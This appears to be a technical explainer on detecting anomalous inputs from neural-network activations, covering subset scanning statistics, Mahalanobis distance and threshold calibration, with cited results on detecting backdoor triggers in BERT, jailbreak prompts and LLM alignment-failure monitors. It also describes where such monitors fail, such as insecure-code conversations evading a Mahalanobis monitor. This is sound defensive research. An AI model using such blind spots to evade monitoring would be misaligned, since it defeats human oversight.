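Histograms lose detail at the extremes, where it matters most for subset scanning. In the four-bin example, every activation in the top bin gets the same p-value range, 0 to 0.05, whether it would have ranked first or fifth. Using narrow bins for the highest few percent of activations, and a separate, empty bin for anything above the background maximum, can reduce this loss.

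Akumu and colleagues suggest that discarding the raw activations may also protect privacy, though they didn't test this. Discarding them makes contamination harder to fix, because to remove a bad input from the background set, the builder has to run it through the network again and subtract its activations from the counts.

### Assuming a bell curve

Another method, which takes less memory, is to store only the mean and standard deviation of each node's background activations. A new activation's *z-score* is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the activations follow a bell curve, a z-score of 3 corresponds to a right-tailed p-value of about 0.0013. Unlike p-values from ranks, p-values from z-scores have no minimum set by M.

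*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to detect backdoor triggers in text given to BERT, a language model from Google. For each node in the outputs of the model's blocks, it calculated an interval of three standard deviations on either side of the clean mean. An input's score is the share of nodes whose activations fall inside their intervals, and a low share suggests a trigger. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, including rare words and biblical style, the average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the best of three earlier detectors. Intervals of four standard deviations did about as well (0.961), while intervals of two and five gave 0.940 and 0.920.

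But activations often don't follow a bell curve. Cintas and colleagues avoided assuming one because the activations in some of their layers were highly skewed. If a node's clean activations follow an exponential distribution, with most small and a few large, about 1.8% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean and none lie that far below it. If all 4,096 nodes in a layer were like this, a clean input would fall outside the interval at about 75 of them, whereas a bell curve predicts 11. At the node with peaks near 1 and 9, the mean is about 5, so an activation in the gap between the peaks gets a z-score near 0 and looks typical.

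*BadActs* can tolerate much of this error because it averages over all the nodes and sets its threshold using clean inputs. Skewed nodes lower the scores of both clean and attacked inputs. Subset scanning is more vulnerable because it searches for the nodes with the most surprising p-values. If the p-values at skewed nodes are too small, the search will tend to choose those nodes for every input, and a real anomaly elsewhere will be harder to detect. Calibrating the final threshold would control false alarms but wouldn't recover the lost detections. Ranking the z-scores instead of converting them with a bell curve avoids the problem, but gives the same p-values as ranking the activations directly.

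### What one activation means in a language model

The description so far applies to nodes that output one number per input. In convolutional image networks, each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Cintas and colleagues treat every position as a separate node, so 16 filters on a 32 × 32 grid make 16,384 nodes. Haroush and colleagues first reduce each grid to one number.

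A language model produces a separate set of activations for every token. Prompts vary in length, and the tenth token of one has little in common with the tenth token of another, so treating each position as a separate node rarely makes sense. Whoever builds the detector has to choose one position or combine the activations from several.

The last token is a common choice because in models that read from left to right, only its activations can reflect the whole prompt. But if prompts end in different words or punctuation, a node may respond to that ending rather than to the whole prompt. Appending the same text to every prompt, as David and Fomin did with their instruction, makes the final token identical. BERT reads in both directions, so Rateike and colleagues could use the marker it adds at the start of each input.

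Averaging a node's activations over all tokens measures the prompt's general character. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that this dilutes signals present in only a few tokens. If a 10-token injection in a 200-token prompt raises a node's activation by four standard deviations, the average rises by only 0.2 of the same standard deviation. Averages also vary more for short prompts, so clean short prompts will get low p-values more often than clean long ones.

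Taking the maximum over tokens preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. The maximum also tends to rise with prompt length, since a prompt of 2,000 tokens has ten times as many chances to produce a high value as one of 200. A long harmless prompt could therefore look anomalous at many nodes.

Experiments don't consistently favour one choice. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) found that using the last token instead of the average improved the detection of false answers by 0.04 to 0.24 AUROC across four models. The last token came at the end of the answer, where a judgement about its truth is most likely to be available. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for identifying environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. Both studies used labelled examples, so their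 results may not apply to p-values.

Another option is to score each token separately and then average the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to show which parts of a text raise the score. Computing p-values this way means ranking each token's activation against those of clean tokens. A background of 200 prompts with 100 tokens each contains 20,000 tokens, but they provide far less information than 20,000 independent inputs because tokens from the same prompt resemble one another.

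## Combining the p-values of many nodes into one score

Ranking the activations in a layer gives one p-value per node, but the detector needs a single score to decide whether to raise an alarm. Averaging the p-values hides an anomaly that affects only a few nodes, while taking the smallest discards the evidence from the others. Subset scanning is meant to avoid both problems by scoring only the most surprising group of nodes.

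J nodes have 2^J subsets, which is 1,024 for ten nodes and about 10^1,233 for a layer of 4,096. A small example is enough to show how the search avoids checking them all. Suppose a layer of ten nodes gives these p-values:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95.

Four are low, and the other six look ordinary.

### Scoring one subset

For a subset S and a significance level α, N(S) is the number of nodes in S, and Nα(S) is the number of those with p-values of α or lower. If the input is clean and S was fixed in advance, the expected value of Nα(S) is α × N(S). A *scan statistic* measures how far the actual count exceeds this. McFowland and colleagues write its general form as

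F(S) = max over α of φ(α, Nα(S), N(S)),

where α can take any value up to a limit, αmax. The function φ must increase with Nα(S) and decrease as N(S) or α increases. It must also be convex, so that twice the expected count is stronger evidence when the counts are large. Because the formula tries many values of α, it can respond to a few very low p-values or to a larger number of moderately low ones.

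There are two common choices of φ. Writing r for the observed share of low p-values, Nα/N, the *Berk-Jones* statistic is

φ = N × [r × ln(r/α) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))].

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed share is from the expected share α. The whole expression is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that the p-values in S are uniform with the hypothesis that values below α are more common than values above it. The formula is also positive when there are too few low p-values, so an implementation should set the score to zero when r is less than α.

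The *Higher Criticism* statistic is

φ = (Nα − N × α) / √(N × α × (1 − α)).

If the nodes are independent, this is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. McFowland and colleagues acknowledge that the p-values may be dependent, but keep the assumption because it makes the score simple and quick to compute.

In the example, four of the ten p-values are 0.04 or lower, while the expected count is 0.4. For the whole layer at α = 0.04, Berk-Jones gives 6.39 and Higher Criticism gives 5.81. For the subset of only the four low p-values, the expected count drops to 0.16, and the scores rise to 12.9 and 9.80. Searching over subsets always raises the scores in this way, because it can leave out the nodes that look normal. This makes the method sensitive to anomalies that affect only part of a layer, but it also gives clean inputs positive scores.

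### Why sorting replaces the search

Suppose α is fixed at 0.04. Adding a node with a p-value of 0.04 or lower raises a subset's score, and adding any other node lowers it. The best subset at this α therefore contains all four low nodes and no others. If α increases from 0.04 to 0.20, no new node qualifies, but four p-values below 0.20 are less surprising than four below 0.04, so the score falls. The only values of α worth trying are therefore the nodes' p-values. This leaves ten candidate subsets to search instead of 1,024: the node with the lowest p-value, the two lowest, the three lowest, and so on.

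This is a simple case of the shortcut that Neill proved for disease maps. It relies on the *linear-time subset scanning property*, which means that, for some k, the k items with the highest priorities form a best-scoring subset. One proof starts with a best-scoring subset that includes one item but leaves out another with a higher priority. Neill shows that, for a large class of scores, either removing the first item or adding the second gives a subset that scores at least as high. Repeating this step produces a best-scoring subset that leaves out no item with a higher priority than one it includes.

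Swapping the two items can lower the score. In one of Neill's examples, a location with 30 cases where 5 were expected has a higher priority than one with 100 cases where 50 were expected. But if a region already has 100 cases and 100 expected, adding the second location raises its score more than adding the first would.

For a single input, Cintas and colleagues give each node a priority of 1 if its p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm has four steps:

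1. Compute the p-value at every node and keep those below αmax.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest, so that p(k) is the k-th lowest.
3. For each k, score the subset made up of the first k nodes, with α = p(k) and N = Nα = k.
4. Return the highest score, along with the nodes and the α that produced it.

Sorting takes time proportional to J × log J, and scoring takes at most J steps. For 4,096 nodes, this is roughly 49,000 comparisons and at most 4,096 scores. The count in step 3 must include the p-value that equals α. If it included only values strictly below α, the subset of four in the example would appear to contain three low p-values.

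The shortcut also assumes that each node has a single p-value. If the detector uses p-value ranges to handle ties, a node's priority is the share of its range below α, which changes with α. McFowland and colleagues prove that only the upper ends of the ranges and αmax need to be tried as values of α, but the detector has to recalculate the priorities and re-sort the nodes for each one. With 200 background inputs, there are at most 201 different upper ends, so this is practical for one layer. It is considerably slower than a single sort, which matters if the detector has to score every prompt as it arrives.

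### The formula for a single input

Every subset in step 3 contains only p-values at or below α, so r is 1. The second term of the Berk-Jones formula disappears, and the score becomes

max over k of k × ln(1/p(k)).

Higher Criticism similarly reduces to the maximum of √(k × (1 − p(k))/p(k)). The two formulas give these results for the example:

| k | p(k) | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
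| 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 | **9.95** |
| 2 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 10.5 | 9.85 |
| 4 | 0.04 | **12.9** | 9.80 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 3.42 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 4.8 | 2.71 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | 2.39 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 1.85 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.73 |

Berk-Jones selects the four nodes with low p-values, while Higher Criticism selects only the node with the lowest, because it gives more weight to how extreme the p-values are and less to how many nodes have them. Under Berk-Jones, two nodes with p-values of 0.1 score the same as one at 0.01, whereas under Higher Criticism the two would need p-values of about 0.02 to match it.

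A single node scores highest because of the subset search, not because of Higher Criticism itself. Over all ten nodes, the statistic is 2.86 at α = 0.01 and 5.81 at α = 0.04, so it is also larger at the cut-off that captures four nodes.

The Berk-Jones score can't be converted directly into a probability, even when the nodes are independent, because the detector chooses nodes after seeing their p-values. If four independent nodes are chosen in advance, the probability that all of them have p-values of 0.04 or lower is 0.04⁴, or about 0.0000026. The score of 12.9 is the negative natural logarithm of this number. But the probability that a clean input with ten independent nodes scores 12.9 or higher on some subset is about 0.0015, nearly 600 times as large.

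### Fisher and Simes

Two older rules combine all the p-values without searching for a subset. *Fisher's statistic* is −2 times the sum of the p-values' natural logarithms, which is 36.9 in the example. If the ten nodes are independent, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom on clean inputs, and the combined p-value is about 0.01.

The *Simes test* multiplies the kth smallest of the J p-values by J/k, for every k, and takes the smallest result. In the example, each of the first four nodes gives 0.10, so the combined p-value is 0.10. Two nodes at 0.02 count the same as one at 0.01, which is also almost exactly true of Higher Criticism after a subset search. When the selected p-values are small, the square of the Higher Criticism score is close to J divided by the Simes result. In the example, the two values are 9.95² = 99 and 10/0.10 = 100. Using Higher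 Criticism to score single inputs is therefore very similar to using the Simes test.

### A few strongly affected nodes or many weakly affected ones

The table below shows how often a clean input would score at least as high as each of three sets of ten p-values under each of the four rules, assuming independent nodes and no limit on α. The first set is the running example. In the second, one node has a p-value of 0.0005 and the rest are spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.95. In the third, every p-value is slightly low (0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40).

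| Affected nodes | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism | Fisher | Simes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, moderately | 0.0015 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
| One, strongly | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| All ten, weakly | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Higher Criticism and Simes suit anomalies that strongly affect one or a few nodes, while Fisher suits those that weakly affect many. Berk-Jones does best when several nodes are moderately affected, and here it matches Fisher when all nodes are weakly affected. McFowland and colleagues found that Berk-Jones outperformed Higher Criticism on some of their real-world tasks with tabular data, and Cintas and colleagues used it for activations.

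However, Berk-Jones can be a poor choice for a small anomaly in a large layer. In a clean layer of 4,096 independent nodes, its score is about 1,500 when α has no limit. Suppose an attack pushes ten nodes above all 9,000 background activations. Those ten nodes alone score only 10 × ln(9,001) ≈ 91, so the search returns a much larger subset. The attack raises the overall score by about 6, while the scores of clean inputs have a standard deviation of about 31. Fisher's statistic rises by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is also easy to miss. Higher Criticism gives the ten nodes a score of 300, while only about 1 in 100 clean inputs would reach 164. Berk-Jones would also detect this attack if αmax were low enough to exclude ordinary p-values.

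The Simes test has a different problem in large layers, because the size of the background set limits how small a p-value can be. For a single node out of 4,096 to bring the combined p-value down to 0.05, its own p-value would have to be about 0.000012, which would require more than 80,000 background inputs.

Haroush and colleagues compared Fisher and Simes on image classifiers. They took the largest output of each filter, combined the filters' p-values within each layer, and then combined the layers. The results are the average share of images from other datasets that the detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

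| Within a layer | Across layers | Images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simes | Fisher | 96.4% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% |
| Fisher | Simes | 90.1% |

Fisher works better across layers, which suggests that these anomalies affect many layers. The researchers propose that Simes works better within a layer either because only a few filters show evidence of the anomaly, or because the filters are so strongly correlated that adding up their p-values is uninformative. The first explanation is unlikely, because the detector still caught 95.2% of the images in another of their experiments, where they kept a random 10% of the filters. If only a few filters had shown evidence, discarding 90% of them should have lowered the detection rate much more. Correlation therefore seems the better explanation, although an adversarial attack may affect fewer filters than a picture from a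 different dataset.

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) also computes p-values for each layer and combines them. It can include p-values for pairs of layers, to capture effects that neither layer shows alone. Haroush and colleagues object that the result isn't a valid p-value, because the method ignores the dependence between layers. This is a fair objection to reading the result as a probability, but it matters less for the alarm, because Raghuram and colleagues set their threshold using the share of clean inputs that exceed it. The false positive rate therefore doesn't depend on the layers being independent. Setting the threshold this way works for all four rules, and a builder should do it with any of them because neighbouring nodes are often correlated.

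### What the selected nodes reveal

Subset scanning returns the selected nodes as well as a score. In the customs example of McFowland and colleagues, if the selected attribute is weight, an inspector immediately knows to look for shipments that are too heavy. A node in a neural network usually has no such label, so an investigator first has to find out what it responds to, for example by looking at the clean inputs that activate it most.

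The selected nodes can still help compare anomalies. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) compares the sizes of the subsets found for different types of generated samples. It also applies principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few, to the activations of the selected nodes, and plots normal, non-creative and creative samples together. An investigator could use similar plots to see whether flagged prompts form clusters, which might correspond to different attacks.

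But the scan returns a subset of nodes for every input, even a clean one. With no limit on α, the subset for a clean input would contain more than a third of the nodes in a large layer. So the selected nodes are worth examining only if their score is high compared with the scores of clean inputs.

Even when the score is high, many of the selected nodes may have been selected by chance. Suppose the scan selects 300 of 4,096 nodes at α = 0.05. About 200 unaffected nodes should have p-values that low by chance, so the anomaly probably accounts for only about 100 of the 300. The nodes with the lowest p-values are more likely to be affected, but the scan doesn't separate affected nodes from unaffected ones. The selection also depends on the scoring rule. In the ten-node example, Berk-Jones selects four nodes and Higher Criticism selects one.

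*Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) addresses how accurately scan statistics select the anomalous items in a graph, where the scan looks for a connected group. It reports a substantial improvement in the accuracy of the detected groups. This suggests that the usual scan statistics can select the wrong items even when they correctly detect an anomaly, though the result may not carry over to network activations, where a subset can contain any nodes.

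The subset also doesn't show what caused the network's answer, because a node can have an unusual activation, and therefore a low p-value, without affecting the output. To test for an effect, an investigator could replace the activations of the selected nodes with values typical of clean inputs, run the rest of the network, and see whether the answer changes. Replacing the activations of the same number of randomly chosen nodes would provide a comparison, because changing hundreds of activations may alter the answer regardless of which nodes are chosen.

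### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that works with TensorFlow, PyTorch and several other machine learning frameworks, implements subset scanning in a Python class called `SubsetScanningDetector`. The documentation page *art.defences.detector.evasion* cites the 2013 method of McFowland and colleagues as the basis of the detector.

Besides supplying the classifier, background data and layer, the user can choose among three scoring functions: Berk-Jones (the default), Higher Criticism and Kolmogorov-Smirnov. Kolmogorov-Smirnov is based on the gap between the observed and expected shares of low p-values. The user has to type its name as `KolmarovSmirnov`, which is how the library misspells it.

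The detector has two main functions:

- `scan` takes one array of presumably clean inputs and another of presumably anomalous ones. It returns the highest subset scores for each array and a single figure for detection power.
- `detect` takes a batch of inputs and returns a report, along with a true-or-false verdict on whether each input is adversarial.

A third function, `fit`, exists in the library's other detectors but raises an error in this one. The method has nothing to train, since the user supplies the background data at the start.

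The documentation doesn't explain how `detect` turns a score into a decision. It lists no setting for a threshold, a false positive rate or αmax, and doesn't specify whether the p-values are right-tailed, left-tailed or two-sided. The detector also doesn't take held-out clean inputs from which it could calculate a threshold. Anyone planning to rely on `detect` would need to read the source code of the installed version first. A safer option is to run `scan` on held-out clean inputs and set the threshold from their scores, instead of using the decisions from `detect`.

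The ten-node example is also a quick test for any implementation. If αmax is above 0.04, the single-input search on those ten p-values should return four nodes and a score of 12.9 with Berk-Jones, and one node and a score of 9.95 with Higher Criticism.

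## When an anomalous input produces an unusual joint pattern, and when it does not

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that detectors based on activations assume that anomalies leave a detectable pattern in the activations. Subset scanning makes the stronger assumption that an anomaly pushes more nodes than expected by chance into the tested tail of their own clean distributions, but an input can be extremely abnormal without having this effect.

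### Whether the anomaly reaches the tails

Rateike and colleagues expected anomalous sentences to produce non-uniform p-values only if the model's activations encode the anomaly. Even then, the anomaly may change each node only slightly.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied the final 512 activations of an image classifier. They used principal component analysis to convert these activations into 512 uncorrelated weighted sums, or components, ordered by variance. The first nine accounted for about 70% of the variance. But unfamiliar and adversarial images also varied more than normal ones along components with very little variance, which contribute little to any single activation.

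For example, suppose low-variance components account for 5% of a node's variance, and an anomaly doubles the standard deviation along them. The chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05 rises from 5% to 33% along those components, but only from 5% to about 7% at the node. Across 4,096 such nodes, the expected number of p-values below 0.05 rises from 205 to about 277. This increase would be a clear sign of an anomaly if the nodes were independent, but could easily be chance if they are strongly correlated.

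An anomaly can also make activations smaller. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that plain-coloured images often produce small activations, which helps explain why some detectors miss them. If a layer's activations are centred on zero, small ones are in the middle of the clean range, so testing each activation for extreme values will miss them. But a clean input is unlikely to make all of them small at once. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed activations, the squared z-scores of a clean input add up to about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. An image that halves every activation reduces the total to about 250. A detector would catch this only if it also flagged improbably small totals.

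Whether the number of nodes with low p-values is unusual depends on how correlated the nodes are. In the earlier example, 120 of 1,000 nodes had low p-values when 50 were expected. The table shows how the strength of this evidence changes with the average correlation between low p-values at different nodes.

| Average correlation | Standard deviation of the count | How far 120 is above 50 |
|---|---|---|
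| 0 | 7 | 10 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 23 | 3 standard deviations |
| 0.05 | 49 | 1.4 standard deviations |

### Ordinary values in an improbable combination

Subset scanning is good at finding many mildly extreme nodes. If 100 independent nodes all have p-values of 0.2, none is remarkable by itself, but together they have a Berk-Jones score of 161. A clean input would typically score about 37.

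It is bad at finding individually ordinary values that rarely occur together. Suppose two nodes each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. When one is high, the other is nearly always high too. The table compares two inputs using the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, the distance from the background mean scaled by the activations' variances and correlations.

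| Activations | Two-sided p-values | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Chance of a clean input at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 45 | about 2 in 10 billion |

The second input is so improbable because the difference between the two activations has a standard deviation of only 0.45 on clean inputs. A difference of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean. A two-sided scan can't distinguish the two inputs because both have the same two p-values. A right-tailed scan does worse, because it gives the ordinary input a higher Berk-Jones score (5.4) than the improbable one (2.7).

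The altered photo of a shoe that a network classifies as a shirt could be an anomaly of this kind. A strong response from either a shoe node or a shirt node is ordinary, but the two nodes rarely respond strongly to the same input. A background set of only shirts would reveal the anomaly, but in other cases the builder may not know which inputs to use for comparison.

The original method for tables was better at detecting such combinations. In 2013, McFowland and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a model of which attributes depend on which others, and calculated how likely each value was given the values it depended on. In the two-node example, if one activation is 1.5, the other should be about 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A value of −1.5 is 6.5 standard deviations too low, so its p-value would be tiny. Ranking each activation separately loses this information. To restore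 it for a layer of 4,096 nodes, we would have to model about 8.4 million pairs. The 2013 method also handled only categorical attributes.

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) use the term "dependency anomalies" for inputs that break the usual relationships between features. They created these anomalies by modelling each feature's distribution separately and drawing the features independently, so each value is typical of its feature but the combination ignores how the features normally vary together. Of the 14 detectors they tested that use no labelled anomalies, the two that ranked best on these anomalies both compare an input with its nearest neighbours.

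### Nodes that copy one another

Ignoring correlation can also make clean inputs look anomalous. Suppose 100 nodes always output the same number. They all have the same p-value, which is 0.05 or less on one clean input in twenty. On those inputs, the Berk-Jones score of all 100 nodes is at least 100 × ln(20), or about 300, because it counts one unusual measurement 100 times. A hundred independent nodes would typically score about 37.

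The score of 161 for 100 nodes with p-values of 0.2 is therefore very strong evidence of an anomaly if the nodes are independent, but if they are copies of one another, one clean input in five will score at least as high.

If an anomaly makes the copied nodes vary independently, the score usually falls, typically to about 37, which is lower than about two-thirds of clean inputs. A detector that scanned only these nodes would have an AUROC of about 0.3, even though the anomaly has eliminated the normal pattern.

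Real nodes are rarely exact copies of each other, but they can be highly redundant. If nine of 512 components hold 70% of the variance, the nodes are equivalent to at most about 18 independent nodes by a common measure (the squared total variance divided by the sum of the components' squared variances).

As with skewed nodes, setting the alarm threshold on clean inputs prevents the extra false alarms but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. Suppose the layer also has 100 independent nodes, and an attack gives 20 of them p-values of 0.001. Together those 20 nodes score 138, which would make the attack easy to detect without the copies. With the copies, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is at least 300, so the detector will usually miss the attack.

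### Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input is

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where a is the list of its activations and μ is their mean over the background set. Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which records the variance of each node and how each pair of nodes varies together. The same distance can be written as

D² = sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over all components,

where yᵢ is the input's distance from the mean along component i and λᵢ is that component's variance. In the two-node example, one component runs along the sum of the activations, with a variance of 1.9, and the other along their difference, with a variance of 0.1. The two inputs are equally far from the mean, with a squared distance of 4.5. Dividing by 1.9 gives 2.4, and dividing by 0.1 gives 45. A hundred copies of a node form a single component with any variance, so the distance counts them once.

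Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which components matter for detection. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, and they used photographs of house numbers as anomalies. Each distance in the table is measured from the mean of the nearest class, except the last, which is measured from the overall mean.

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 components | 0.939 |
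| Mahalanobis, components 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis, components 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | 0.893 |

Components 10 to 512 were enough for detection, although a classifier using only those components was right just 20.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for one using the first nine. Keeping only the high-variance components to save memory may therefore discard the best evidence. Ignoring the classes and measuring the Mahalanobis distance from one overall mean gave the same AUROC of 0.939, which suggests that the method can also be used on models without classes.

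Low-variance components are also the hardest to estimate. With 200 background inputs and 4,096 nodes, the background doesn't vary at all along 3,897 of the 4,096 components. Their estimated variance is zero, so the distance is undefined. Even 9,000 inputs are not enough. If the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distances of the background inputs average about 4,096, but those of new clean inputs average about 7,500. A threshold based on the background inputs would flag almost every new clean input.

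### Shrinking the covariance matrix

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, such as a matrix with the same variances but no correlations. The distance is then defined even when there are more nodes than inputs. The table shows the effect on the two-node example.

| Weight on the simpler matrix | D² for 1.5 and −1.5 | D² for 1.5 and 1.5 | Average D² for clean inputs |
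|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 16 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

More shrinkage makes the distance depend less on poorly estimated correlations, but also makes it less sensitive to inputs that break correlations. At 100% shrinkage, the distance cannot distinguish the two inputs. The builder can choose the shrinkage weight that best fits held-out clean inputs, which requires no examples of anomalies. But with only 200 inputs, the distance along most components depends entirely on the simpler matrix, so it reflects the builder's assumption more than the data.

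*Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) describes another way to make the weights less extreme. Its score measures how much removing an input reduces the diversity of a dataset. In practice, the score often weights each component by its variance to the power q − 1, with q between 0 and 1. This is nearly the Mahalanobis weighting when q is close to 0, and the components count almost equally when q is close to 1. Across 148 datasets of image and text embeddings (activations that summarise an input), the score had an average rank of 2.35 among 12 methods, compared with 3.80 for a version of Mahalanobis distance that allows several clusters. However, the detectors were fitted to data that already contained anomalies, so the ranking might differ if they were fitted to clean data.

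### When the bell curve doesn't fit

The covariance matrix describes a distribution fully only if the activations follow a multivariate bell curve. Müller and Hein found that activations in several image classifiers were far from this shape. Their norm (overall size) varied much more than a bell curve allows, and inputs whose activations had small norms got small distances whether or not they were familiar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector missed 58.2% of unfamiliar images on a SwinV2 network and 31.3% on a ViT network, although the SwinV2 network was the better classifier.

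One remedy is to divide each input's activations by their norm before calculating the mean and covariance. This takes almost no extra computation, and it improved detection consistently across 44 models. But if an anomaly scales all the activations by the same factor, the division removes every sign of it.

Mahalanobis distance is also poor at detecting anomalies that affect only a small part of a large layer. For 4,096 independent nodes, the squared distance of clean inputs has a standard deviation of about 90. If ten nodes are each four standard deviations above their means, the squared distance rises by about 150, or 1.7 of its standard deviations, which is easy to miss. The improbable pair of 1.5 and −1.5 adds only about 43 in a layer of this size. A Higher Criticism scan with 9,000 background inputs would usually detect the ten shifted nodes.

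### Whitening, sparse autoencoders and nearest neighbours

*Whitening* converts the activations into components and scales each to a variance of 1. A scan can then compute p-values for the components instead of the nodes. The input with activations of 1.5 and −1.5 gets the smallest possible p-value on the component that represents their difference, and a hundred copies of a node become one component. However, whitening needs the same covariance estimate as Mahalanobis distance, and it can hide anomalies that are easy to see at individual nodes. If it spread the deviations of the ten extreme nodes evenly over 4,096 components, each component would move by only 0.2 standard deviations. The results are also harder to interpret, because each component the scan returns may involve every node in the layer.

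A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that represents a layer's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any input. A feature can represent a combination of nodes, so an unusual combination might activate a feature that is inactive on clean inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested this by counting active features that were never active on the trusted data. On Llama 3.1 8B, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on the activations, and the two detectors' results were almost perfectly correlated across datasets and layers (0.99). Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so these results are not a strong argument for using one. Two ordinary features can also form an improbable combination, just as two nodes can, so the autoencoder only partly solves the original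 problem.

*Nearest-neighbour* methods measure how far an input is from the most similar background inputs. They don't require a covariance matrix or assume that activations follow a bell curve. In the two-node example, many clean inputs are close to (1.5, 1.5) and practically none are close to (1.5, −1.5). The detector must store the background activations and search them for every new input. Nodes with large variances can also dominate the distance unless the builder rescales them.

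The *local outlier factor* is a variant that compares how crowded an input's neighbourhood is with how crowded the surrounding neighbourhoods are. It came second on dependency anomalies in the tests by Han and colleagues. But on one set of CIFAR-10 embeddings, Pasarkar and Dieng measured an AUROC of 0.519 for it, against 0.855 for a simpler nearest-neighbour score. This may be because the data included groups of similar anomalies that became one another's neighbours, which a clean background would prevent.

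*ADBench* found no unsupervised method that was consistently best, a result that *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) also emphasises. It therefore seems sensible to run a subset scan alongside a distance-based detector and give each one half of the tolerable false alarms. The scan can detect a few extreme nodes whose effect the distance would dilute, and the distance can detect broken correlations that the scan can't.

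### Ordinary-looking anomalies and harmless novelty

No way of combining activations can detect a difference that the network doesn't represent. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combined a safety classifier with the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of safe conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the combination caught only 1.8% of conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code. The paper suggests that a network's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. A different layer or network might retain them.

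Detectors can also lose much of their power against an attacker who knows how they work.

The same combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the safety classifier alone flagged none. Swahili was new to the detector and easy to recognise in the activations, unlike insecure code, which was dangerous but resembled familiar inputs. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate for unsafe conversations. Twenty were probably enough because they added variance along the components that separate Swahili from English, and the distance divides by that variance.

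Harmless inputs can also resemble dangerous ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake cause many false alarms in existing jailbreak detectors. A detector based on clean inputs should raise fewer of these false alarms if its background set includes harmless prompts with alarming words, but the builder also needs to check that it still catches real attacks that use the same words.

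## Calibrating the score and setting the alarm threshold

A scan score is hard to interpret without knowing the scores of clean inputs, because clean scores grow with the number of nodes. A score of 12.9 was strong evidence of an anomaly in the ten-node example, but it would be far below the clean average of about 1,500 in a layer of 4,096 independent nodes.

### How the clean score grows

When a clean input passes through J independent nodes, its p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the kth lowest is about k/J. The Berk-Jones score of the k lowest is therefore about

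k × ln(J/k).

Adding nodes raises this score until ln(J/k) falls to 1. This happens at k = J/e, where the score is also J/e. The network that Speakman and colleagues scanned in 2018 had 96,800 nodes, so for a clean input, both the score and the number of nodes selected would be about 35,600, with p-values up to 0.37 among the selected nodes.

### Choosing αmax

The builder can lower the clean score by setting αmax, the largest significance level the search may use. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) uses the same kind of scan to find groups of people who respond unusually to a treatment, and describes αmax as setting how extreme a value must be to count as significant.

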